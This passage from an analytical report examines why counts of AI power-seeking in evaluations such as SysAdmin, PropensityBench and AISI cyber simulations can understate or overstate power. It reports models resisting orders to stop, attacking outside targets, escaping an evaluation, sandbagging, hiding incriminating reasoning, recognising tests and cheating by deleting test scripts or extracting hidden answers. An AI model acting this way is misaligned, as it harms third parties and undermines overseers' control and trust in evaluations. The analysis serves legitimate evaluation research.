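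The researchers also excluded some behaviour from the power-seeking rate that another team might have included. Partway through some runs, they sent the model a security alert that contained a code from its original instructions and told it to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts. The researchers scored these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification, even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Scoring them separately is defensible, because Opus argued that the alert was a trick. The alert came as a user message rather than a system message, and the researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation. But a reader who knows only that Opus sought power in 1.03% of tasks would not expect it to refuse most orders to stop.

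### What the 100% detection rate shows

Azarm and colleagues also ran a positive control to check that their test detects the behavior it looks for when that behavior is known to be present. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to "acquire additional system privileges", expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and persist despite signals to terminate. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human evaluators agreed.

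The 100% therefore measures how reliably the judge noticed power-seeking that the researchers had ordered, not how often the model succeeded in gaining power. The judge also scores intentions, so it can flag a run in which the model completed no power-seeking act. In one published transcript, it gave Opus 4.6 half a point for self-preservation because the model had thought about going back to repair earlier tasks, although it didn't. The control involved only one of the seven models, and that model was also the judge, so the human check is important.

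We also can't compare the 100% directly with the 5.56%, because the first is a share of runs and the second is a share of tasks. Each run has ten tasks, so it has ten chances to be positive. If Gemini's power-seeking tasks had been spread randomly across its ordinary runs, a rate of 5.56% per task would have put at least one in about 44% of them. The gap is also smaller in the paper's table of average scores than between the headline figures. The control runs averaged 0.093 on overall power-seeking, while the same model averaged 0.06 without the special instructions. One explanation would be that the judge flagged about one task in each control run.

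Even so, the control runs are good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can perform at least some of these acts when told to. In about 94% of its tasks under ordinary instructions, the same model in the same sandbox did nothing that the judge flagged. A model that is able to perform such acts can therefore still have a low count.

For the other six models, we have to look at the tasks themselves. A model that can configure the remote login program can almost certainly add a line to the file of accepted keys. Opus 4.6 completed 75 to 81% of its tasks, depending on the condition, so it was clearly competent at this work. The zero for Grok 4 Fast is harder to interpret. It completed only 31 to 43% of its tasks and usually moved on from difficult ones after four or five turns, so it spent little time in the long attempts where other models' rates rose.

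*SchemeArena* (2026) makes the comparison more systematic for scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own aims. It separates the conditions under which agents scheme voluntarily from how well they scheme with guidance. If Azarm and colleagues had run their control on all seven models and recorded which acts succeeded, they would have had evidence of what each model could do alongside its low rate.

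### Why a low rate doesn't mean little power

Opus 4.6 was the administrator of the computer throughout the tasks, and it could have locked out other users or deleted their files in any task where it did neither. Someone who reads that Opus sought power in about 1% of tasks and concludes that it had little power over the computer commits the exercise fallacy.

The inference also fails if we change the model's power and leave its habits alone. If the researchers had given Opus an account that could only read files, it would have lost most of its power over the machine. Its count might have stayed at 1% or fallen to zero, but it could hardly have fallen as much as its power did. If they had instead connected the machine to a thousand others, Opus would have had far more power, but a model that never took more than it needed would still have scored zero.

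The benchmark study *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference especially clear because the testers grant the access themselves. The researchers gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools, any of which could do the job. Three of the tools had narrow privileges and three had broad ones. For instance, a model that has to answer a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open emails and files. The researchers counted the tasks in which a model used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

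Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 did so in just under 10%. It went straight to a broad tool in only five tasks, but switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. The researchers had made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to privileges, such as connection errors.

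Every model in this test had permission to use all six tools. A model that always used the narrow calendar reader could have read the emails just as easily as a model that did read them. The count therefore measures how readily a model uses broad access it already has. It also includes the unneeded use of high privileges, which SysAdmin's judge partly ignored, so GPT-5.2's results in the two tests measure different things.

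### How MACHIAVELLI scored power

Azarm and colleagues took their definition of power-seeking from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and chooses from a list of actions. Annotations attached to the scenes record ethical violations, harm to other characters and power. As Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe it, the power score is

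$$\text{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(E_{\text{watts}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{well-being}} + E_{\text{influence}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the player's policy, its way of choosing actions, and $k$ is the number of times it plays. Each $E$ adds up one kind of power across all the scenes in a playthrough. The watts term covers physical energy, the money term covers economic power, and the other two cover the player's influence on characters' well-being and on social status.

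The benchmark defines power as an ability to influence the state of the world, which is close to how this report uses the word. But its formula adds up only what happened in the scenes the player reached. The money term comes closest to counting what the player holds, and the terms for well-being and social status count effects on other people. None of these terms includes what the player could have done in scenes it never reached.

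Suppose a merchant offers two players a large bribe, and one takes it while the other refuses. The first gets a higher power score, although both were equally able to take the money. Every player starts a given game in the same position with the same choices, so differences in score come from what the players choose and how skilfully they pursue their aims. If we read the score as a measure of power, we commit the exercise fallacy, even though the definition avoids it.

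Differences in skill make it hard to compare players' power scores. Mujtaba and colleagues tested several players on ten of the games and set the score of a player choosing at random to 100. A player trained by reinforcement learning to collect points scored 164 for power. Pan's version of that player, with an added penalty for harmful choices during training, scored 106. A small language model, LLaMA 2 7B, scored 101, but it was hardly better than chance at the games. It earned 12.8 points, compared with 12.0 for random choice and 29.7 for the player trained only to collect points. We therefore can't tell from its power score what it would have done if it had understood how to play well.

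### Newer tests of what models choose

More recent designs try to distinguish unwilling models from unable ones. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) scores task completion and the use of forbidden shortcuts separately. It detects shortcuts through changes in the sandbox's files and services, so the count almost never depends on a judge's reading of the model's reasoning. It tested ten models on seven tasks, with eight variants of each task and three repetitions of each variant. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 samples (5.1%).

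In one task, a team's cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is running out. The model can ask for more money or move credits from another team without the required approval from the finance department. In the variant where the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from the other team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in any of its 168 samples, but it almost certainly had the power to move the credits, because the environment included a transfer tool that would have solved the problem immediately. This example is clearer than SysAdmin's control because we can assess the power of the model with the zero count.

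The variants also show what affects how often models take the shortcut. Models took it in four of 210 samples when the rules forbade it and the official route was open, and in 37 of 210 when the official route was blocked. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. The reported differences imply about 17 cases in 210 when the rules permitted a useful shortcut, and one case when the rules permitted a useless shortcut. The total of 86 therefore includes about 18 cases in which the model broke no rule. These cases belong in the study because they help to explain the behaviour, but someone counting power-seeking actions might well exclude them.

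A third design gives models simulated powers. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) equips models with imitation tools for dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves). Each task offers a safe tool and a harmful one, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool keeps returning errors, and the testers add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose harmful tools in 79.0% of cases. o4-mini did so in 15.8% of cases when the tools had alarming names and in 59.3% when they had harmless-sounding ones, although the tools and warnings were otherwise the same.

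PropensityBench, like the other two tests, counts a model's choices. Its dangerous tools are imitations, so a high score doesn't mean that the model could carry out the imitated actions unaided, and the researchers say that it couldn't.

Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, rates how models behave in conversations. One model runs simulated scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. According to The Decoder, the scored qualities include power-seeking. Anthropic's pilot covered 14 models and 111 starting instructions. The scores are meant to pick out worrying transcripts for people to read, and for that purpose it matters little whether the power-seeking score measures power well.

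### Why test propensity at all?

The designers of these tests can fairly reply that they weren't trying to measure power. Azarm and colleagues present SysAdmin as a measure of propensity, and Sehwag and colleagues explicitly distinguish what a model can do from what it would do. They argue that the second is worth studying because tests of capability can go out of date quickly. A model may hide what it can do, or gain new abilities from fine-tuning or better tools. If a model is inclined to use a dangerous tool whenever it has one, it is better to find out before it gets a real one.

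Propensity also matters to the argument that AI systems could escape human control. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a leading version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One premise is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Another is that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Someone could accept the first premise and reject the second, and a capability test would not settle the disagreement. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues likewise say in *Propensity Inference* (2026) that the likelihood of losing control depends centrally on whether AI systems are inclined to act against human intentions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, treats both capabilities and propensities as useful for the same assessment.

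This defence seems right. If two models have the same power to send money from a bank, but one attempts a theft once in ten thousand payments and the other once in ten, the second poses a greater risk. To a first approximation, the chance of a theft is the chance that the model tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, so an evaluator needs both numbers. A model that tries on 5% of occasions and succeeds in 2% of its attempts will steal on 0.1% of occasions. If it becomes skilled enough to succeed every time, that rises to 5%, even though its propensity has not changed.

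A model rarely seeking power in a test is therefore much better evidence that it has a low propensity to seek power in similar settings than that it has little power. How strong this evidence is depends on which settings count as similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.56% in SysAdmin and 79.0% in PropensityBench. These scores are compatible because the tests use different definitions and offer different opportunities, but neither can be the model's overall propensity to seek power. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* criticises single summary scores because they change with the mix of situations in the benchmark. SysAdmin's average would probably have been higher if more of its tasks had led to long struggles.

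A low rate can also have more than one explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues consider a model that seldom interferes with attempts to shut it down. It may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may avoid interfering with any process that people have set up. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in a shutdown test, but different behaviour when something threatens the model's existence without looking like a shutdown. The researchers therefore prefer to vary one feature of a situation at a time and measure how the rate changes. If the model interferes more when interference would save it, that is better evidence of self-preservation than a raw count.

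The first versions of their own tests typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and they had to modify the tests until some appeared. Another problem with raw counts, therefore, is that the absolute rate reflects how hard the designers searched as well as what the model is like. Using over 600,000 samples from 23 models, they compared strategic features, such as a threat to the model or a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, with features that should not matter to a strategic agent, such as irrelevant text. The two groups predicted behaviour about equally well, which suggests that much of what these tests count has little to do with a calculated pursuit of power.

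Finally, power and propensity may not be independent. Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that power-seeking in practice depends on how an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. As a small example, models in *Instrumental Choices* took permitted shortcuts far more often when the shortcuts were useful. A model with little to gain from extra access in a test may have much more to gain in a long deployment, and so may seek it more often. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that SysAdmin's short tasks may not leave enough time for this to happen, and suggest future tests lasting days or weeks.

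## Why can a low count of power-seeking actions hide latent power?

A low count can hide latent power because a system may have had no opportunity or reason to use its power, or the testers may have given it too little memory or time to do so. It may have recognised the test, or performed badly on purpose. If power-seeking actions are rare, a short series of runs can miss them by chance.

### Nothing within reach

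SysAdmin's rates, none of them above 6%, may partly reflect a lack of opportunity. The model already had root permissions, so it had little left to gain on the computer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a test that put more within the model's reach. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes simulated security exercises in which a model has to break into a named target and has already failed many times. The model also appears to have internet access that nobody meant to give it. Other language models simulated the network and the people on it, so no real system was at risk. The researchers recorded how often the model left the exercise and attacked an outside open-source project whose code the target seemed to depend on.

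According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Souly and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because some runs used up their budget while the model was still stuck at an early stage, such as opening an account under a false name.

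We can't conclude that Astra has a stronger tendency to seek power than the models in SysAdmin, because no model took both tests and an AISI run could last up to 200 turns, compared with 25 for a SysAdmin task. AISI also wrote its scenarios to bring the behaviour out, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use.

A better comparison in AISI's data keeps the model the same. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing, Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the figure fell to 4 of 49. A tester who had used only the second wording would have reported about 8% instead of 52% for a model with the same weights and tools. The ranking of models also depends on the setting. OpenAI tested Astra in browsing and office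 work and found it significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions, the reverse of AISI's ranking.

Such opportunities also arise outside simulations. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached it. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had broken out of one of its internal security evaluations. Also in July, AISI ran seven models on two practice networks, 122 runs in all, and two of the models took action against real people and organisations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical report as saying that it had deliberately given these models internet access, so they did not have to escape.

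If AISI had cut the connection, it would presumably have counted none of these acts. In Morriss's terms, the agents would have lost the ableness to reach anyone outside, and a count of zero would have correctly described what they could do that day. But they would have kept the ability, and would have regained the ableness as soon as somebody connected them. A test in a sealed environment is therefore most misleading when its readers want to know what agents could do in a deployment that isn't sealed.

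### No reason to act

A model also needs some reason to take more than it has. In SysAdmin, Claude Opus 4.6 often compared its pass rate with the researchers' 70% threshold, and when it was below the threshold, it went back to repair tasks it had already failed. It wrote openly in its notes that it did this to avoid termination. Azarm and colleagues saw this behavior much more often in the two conditions where they threatened termination. Opus had the access it needed for these repairs in every condition, but a tester who left out the threat would have seen it make them much less often.

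A difficult task can also give a model a reason to seek power. The judge flagged long tasks more often than short ones, possibly because a few tasks were both hard and likely to prompt power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues adjusted for which task the model was doing and still found more power-seeking when a model needed more turns. Among individual models, the pattern was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and Gemini's tendency to invent tasks may explain its result.

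Grok 4 Fast gave up early, so it rarely struggled for long. None of its 1,576 commands touched the folder containing the tests, so it could not have cheated by reading them. Azarm and colleagues suggest that this kind of cheating requires knowledge of how the tests work, pressure to succeed and an unwillingness to accept failure. Something similar is probably true of power-seeking, since a model that stops early never finds out what it could gain. A developer who trained Grok to persist, just to make it more useful, might raise its count of power-seeking actions without teaching it anything new about seeking power.

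In AISI's simulations, by contrast, the model has a reason to attack from the start. In one published example, its starting notes record more than nineteen hours of work without any access to the target. Astra justified attacking outsiders partly by saying it had no other route left. Because the testers created this motive, the attack rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work. But the test was meant to find out whether the model would attack under those conditions, which a test with only easy tasks could not have shown.

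### Weak elicitation

A model with an opportunity and a reason still has to notice the opportunity, remember it and carry out a plan over many steps. How well it does this depends partly on its harness.

The clearest measurement comes from a benchmark unrelated to power-seeking. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In Standard, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

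The two best scores come from different reasoning effort settings. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, Sol solved all six once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI benefits from reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found an effect in the same direction in its own tests of Astra.

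People who overlook the harness can also misjudge the difference between two models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

The higher score is the better measure of Astra's capability, while the power of a particular copy depends on the harness it runs in. But the copy's owner can install a better harness in an afternoon, and an agent that can run programs may be able to build part of one itself. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own search programs, game models and lasting notes. A low score in a bare harness is therefore weak evidence about what the same weights could do a month later.

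No one has run SysAdmin's tasks in two harnesses, so we don't know how much its counts depend on the harness. Azarm and colleagues left each model at its provider's default reasoning effort. They mention that collaborators have seen the same model behave differently at different effort levels, and they plan to test whether power-seeking changes too.

A time limit can have as large an effect as a poor harness. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the leading models seem to improve. In December 2026 it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had expected to withstand every model released that year. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6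 hours. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, it would have recorded failures in more than half of them. A misconfigured router made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended, but the time limit would still have mattered. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI describes the results as a minimum.

AISI's later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) analyses the reasons models gave for not completing attacks outside the exercise. Some reasons were that the attack would be out of scope or harmful, others were practical barriers, and many transcripts mixed the two. Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could take in, so its attack rates might have been higher in a longer test. All of these runs lower the count in the same way, but only the practical barriers suggest any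 lack of power, and a better harness might have removed even those.

### Recognising the test and holding back

SysAdmin's designers tried to make the test resemble ordinary work, and they read the transcripts for signs that a model had recognised it as a test. But Souly and colleagues found that their tools for analysing whole transcripts sometimes missed passages in which Astra identified its surroundings as simulated. Models can also learn a good deal about their testers. In another experiment, AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

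A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, which would make the count too low. SysAdmin provides a little evidence against a large effect. The judge flagged 15 of 700 tasks (2.14%) when the models were warned that their work would be reviewed for shortcuts, and 14 of 700 (2.00%) when they weren't. But being told about a review is different from realising that the work isn't real, so the result doesn't settle whether models behave better when they recognise a test.

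In AISI's simulations, recognising the test may have raised the count. Astra sometimes said it was attacking targets because they weren't real, and Souly and colleagues think this may partly explain why its rate was higher than Sol's. They also doubt that the reasons it gave were always the real ones. Astra once argued that a 64-character string must be fake because it had only 63 characters. It often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another. Because recognition could raise or lower the count, testers who know only that a model recognised the test can't tell how to correct for it.

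A model might also use its knowledge of the test to hide what it can do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in some adversarial situations. OpenAI also found that the model could shape its written reasoning to leave no incriminating evidence. These findings don't establish how often Astra does either in ordinary use.

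A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, could mislead testers both when they count its power-seeking actions and when they test its abilities. Suppose Agent B, the invoice sorter that left the administrator's password alone, scores zero for power-seeking. The testers then ask it to log in with a password to see whether it knows how. If B fails on purpose, the two results agree, and the testers become more confident of a false conclusion. Some judges, such as SysAdmin's, also read the model's notes, and they would lose some of their evidence if the model wrote innocent-looking ones. Azarm and colleagues report no sign of deliberate underperformance in their models.

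In 2025 AISI ran an auditing game, an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Another possible check is to train the model briefly. If training on a few examples raises its score sharply, then by Donoway and colleagues' argument the model probably already had most of what it needed. The jump would mean that the first score was too low, but not that the model had lowered it deliberately.

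OpenAI accepts the general limitation in its own testing. A correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### How much does a zero rule out?

A model's clean record might be luck, even if the model had every opportunity and hid nothing, and the judge missed nothing. In SysAdmin, each model did ten tasks per run, with ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 400 tasks in 40 conversations. Grok 4 Fast's rate was zero after correction for the judge's errors, so one flagged task in 400 would also have come out as roughly zero.

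If a model seeks power at a true rate of $r$ per task, and each task is independent of the others, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ tasks is $(1-r)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 400 tasks, this gives a rate of about 0.75%. A model with a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

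But the tasks may not be independent. The model's earlier actions stay in the conversation, so it may carry a cautious or greedy approach from one task to the next. In the extreme case, it behaves the same way in all ten tasks, so the researchers have only 40 independent observations and the upper bound is about 7.2%. Azarm and colleagues also use 40 runs per model in their formula for the margin of error.

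These two bounds agree if the tasks are independent, because a rate of 0.75% per task would put at least one event in about 7.2% of ten-task conversations. They differ only if events cluster. For example, a model could behave well in 93% of conversations and seek power in every task of the other 7%, which would make its rate per task about 7% as well. Real events do cluster. AISI counted 19 actions in its July incident, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors".

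Both bounds also apply only to the tasks in the test. All 40 conversations used the same ten tasks in the same order, so the sample size for generalising to other administrative work is closer to ten, and the formula gives a bound of 26%. Even if the ten tasks had been a random sample, up to about a quarter of all such jobs could reliably lead the model to seek power. The researchers instead chose tasks in which extra access might look useful. That choice probably makes a clean record more reassuring than the 26% bound alone, but we can't say by how much.

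A rate far below any of these bounds can still matter if many people use the model. A model that seeks power in one task in a thousand has about a two-in-three chance of not seeking power in any of 400 independent tasks. In a million tasks, it would seek power about a thousand times. Testers would need about 30,000 independent tasks with no power-seeking to bring the bound down to one in ten thousand.

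However small the bound becomes, it limits only how often the model seeks power in tasks like these, not what the model can do. Suppose one model can't add a login key to a file, and another can do so immediately but never does unless the task requires it. Both have a rate of zero, and four million tasks without a power-seeking action would not distinguish them, though a single run in which the researchers asked for the key probably would.

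GPT-5.5 may be a real case of this. It completed no attacks on outsiders in AISI's September simulations, although Souly and colleagues tested it on fewer scenarios. Earlier in the year, AISI had called it one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and it was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated attacks from start to finish. The September attacks required somewhat different skills, since they also involved deceiving the people who maintain the software, but GPT-5.5's lack of completed attacks in September is poor evidence that it lacked the capability.

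### Power that works without being used

Better tests would help with all of this, but in human affairs, even an observer who saw everything can get a low count because people already comply with the powerful. Lukes holds that power is most effective when it is least observable. The regime whose writers censor themselves is one example. Lukes also quotes Hunter's study of a city where people had come to obey the leaders out of habit. Demands for change were often weak, and the leaders saw no need to consult the public about each small adjustment. A researcher who counted confrontations there would have found few, because the leaders were already getting what they wanted.

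People change their behaviour because of what AI systems might do. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline, Engadget reports. This is like a householder who anticipates burglars and fits a stronger lock, and the lock leaves them with less power over her house. Lukes instead has in mind cases like the self-censoring writers, whose silence suits the regime.

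Some everyday cases come closer. A person who has learned that a chatbot refuses a certain kind of request may stop making it. The number of refusals then falls, although the chatbot is still just as disposed to refuse. A job applicant may rewrite her CV to suit the software she expects to screen it. In both cases, however, it is more natural to credit the power to people than to the software, because the developer who trained the chatbot to refuse and the employer who set up the screening are the ones who get their way.

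An AI system would have this kind of power itself only if people gave way to something it tends to pursue against their wishes. That could begin with behavior like that in SysAdmin, where Opus 4.6 rejected most of the alerts that told it to abandon its task. If it did the same in an office, its operators might learn to expect this, stop sending such orders and wait for it to finish. There would then be no resistance in the logs, although the system would be completing tasks that people had wanted to stop. The operators might also have stopped sending orders for innocent reasons. Lukes cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people comply with those who dominate them, which includes getting something in return. The operators might have decided that the finished work was worth more to them than the interruption.

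This example is hypothetical, and operators can usually switch off an agent that ignores an order. There seems to be no good evidence that any AI system yet has this kind of power over people. A count of resisted orders could not detect such power, because the count would fall as the power grew. A researcher would have to ask the operators which orders they had stopped giving, and why.

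## Why can a high count, or a success in a test, overstate power?

A high count overstates an agent's power when it includes failed attempts, or acts that the agent performed only because the testers told it to. An agent may also act often because it is weak. A success overstates the agent's power when nobody resisted, when the agent was lucky or exploited the scoring, or when it had help that it wouldn't have elsewhere.

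### Attempts and orders

Azarm and colleagues wanted to measure propensity, so a failed attempt to gain administrator rights in SysAdmin could count as much as a successful one. Counting this way can overstate an agent's power. If one agent tries ten times to open a locked account and fails every time, while another gets in on its only try, the first has a count of ten and the second a count of one.

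The testers' instructions can also raise a count. In SysAdmin's control runs, the researchers ordered Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power and to persist despite signals to stop. Its average score for resisting a change of goal was 0.750 in those runs, compared with 0.029 in ordinary runs. The instructions raised the score about 26-fold without making the model more able to resist, since its weights were the same and it could have ignored an order to stop in either case.

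### An undefended network

Testers who want to know whether a model can attack a computer network usually have to build the network themselves and decide how much resistance it offers. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

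AISI says the network lacked the active defenders and defensive tooling that a well-defended company would have, and that the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. The model also started with access to the network, and the testers explicitly told it to attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody has gained access to them. It says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

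The lack of a penalty for setting off alerts matters a good deal if an attacker can keep trying. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If a security team notices the first failure and closes the way in, the agent's chance is only 30%, or lower if the team can interrupt an attempt.

### Luck

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, then at the usual 95% level, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. For 6 in 10, the range is about 26% to 88%. If the April and May checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. Other evidence does suggest that the newer checkpoint is stronger. AISI reports that it also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack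 on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

The philosopher Brian Barry used "luck" in another sense that is useful here. As Lukes and Haglund report, he defined an actor's luck as the probability of getting what it wants without trying, and its decisiveness as the amount that trying adds to that probability:

$$P(\text{outcome if the agent tries}) = \text{luck} + \text{decisiveness}$$

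Suppose an agent asks a simulated manager for more storage on a shared server and gets it in 80% of runs. If the manager adds the storage in 70% of runs without the request, the agent's decisiveness is 10 percentage points. Barry distinguishes this from the agent's power, which depends on how much opposition it could overcome. In an example from Lukes and Haglund, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

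Keith Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky" when the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund think this way of talking can hide power. They object that a lasting match between a group's interests and what happens can't plausibly be due to chance alone, because unequal power keeps the arrangement going. The objection is serious for societies, and it might one day apply to AI agents that had shaped the rules they worked under. It is weak in the storage example, because the testers wrote the manager's instructions and the agent had no part in making the manager generous.

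### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can also record a success when the agent hasn't done the task. In June 2026, this happened so often with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could not settle on a figure for the model.

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might take five minutes to finish a task that would take an expert two hours.

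METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. Such a curve can take the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the expert's time, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half. For a strong model, the position of that point depends heavily on the longest tasks, and there aren't many of them. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, it had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

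In its report on Sol, METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for Sol depended on how it scored these attempts.

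| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The 270-hour figure is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and it counts cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The standard rule gives the narrowest interval, but it counts cheating as failure, even though the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating.

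METR believes Sol is not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, but it bases this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might get different figures from the same weights.

A model that can exploit a test has the power to obtain a passing score, but it may lack the power to do the work that the score was supposed to represent. Azarm and colleagues met the same problem in SysAdmin. GPT-5.2 completed 57% of the SysAdmin tasks under the ordinary instructions and 75% when the researchers both threatened to terminate it and warned that they would look for shortcuts. It also gamed the tests most in that condition, so the researchers can't tell whether the higher score came from more effort or more cheating. In one task, after struggling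 for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script.

### Help that ends with the test

A test often supplies things that an agent would have to find for itself outside the test. SysAdmin's models saw the results of automatic checks while they worked, which few real administrators can count on. In The Last Ones, the testers had planted a route through the network, so there was certain to be a way in.

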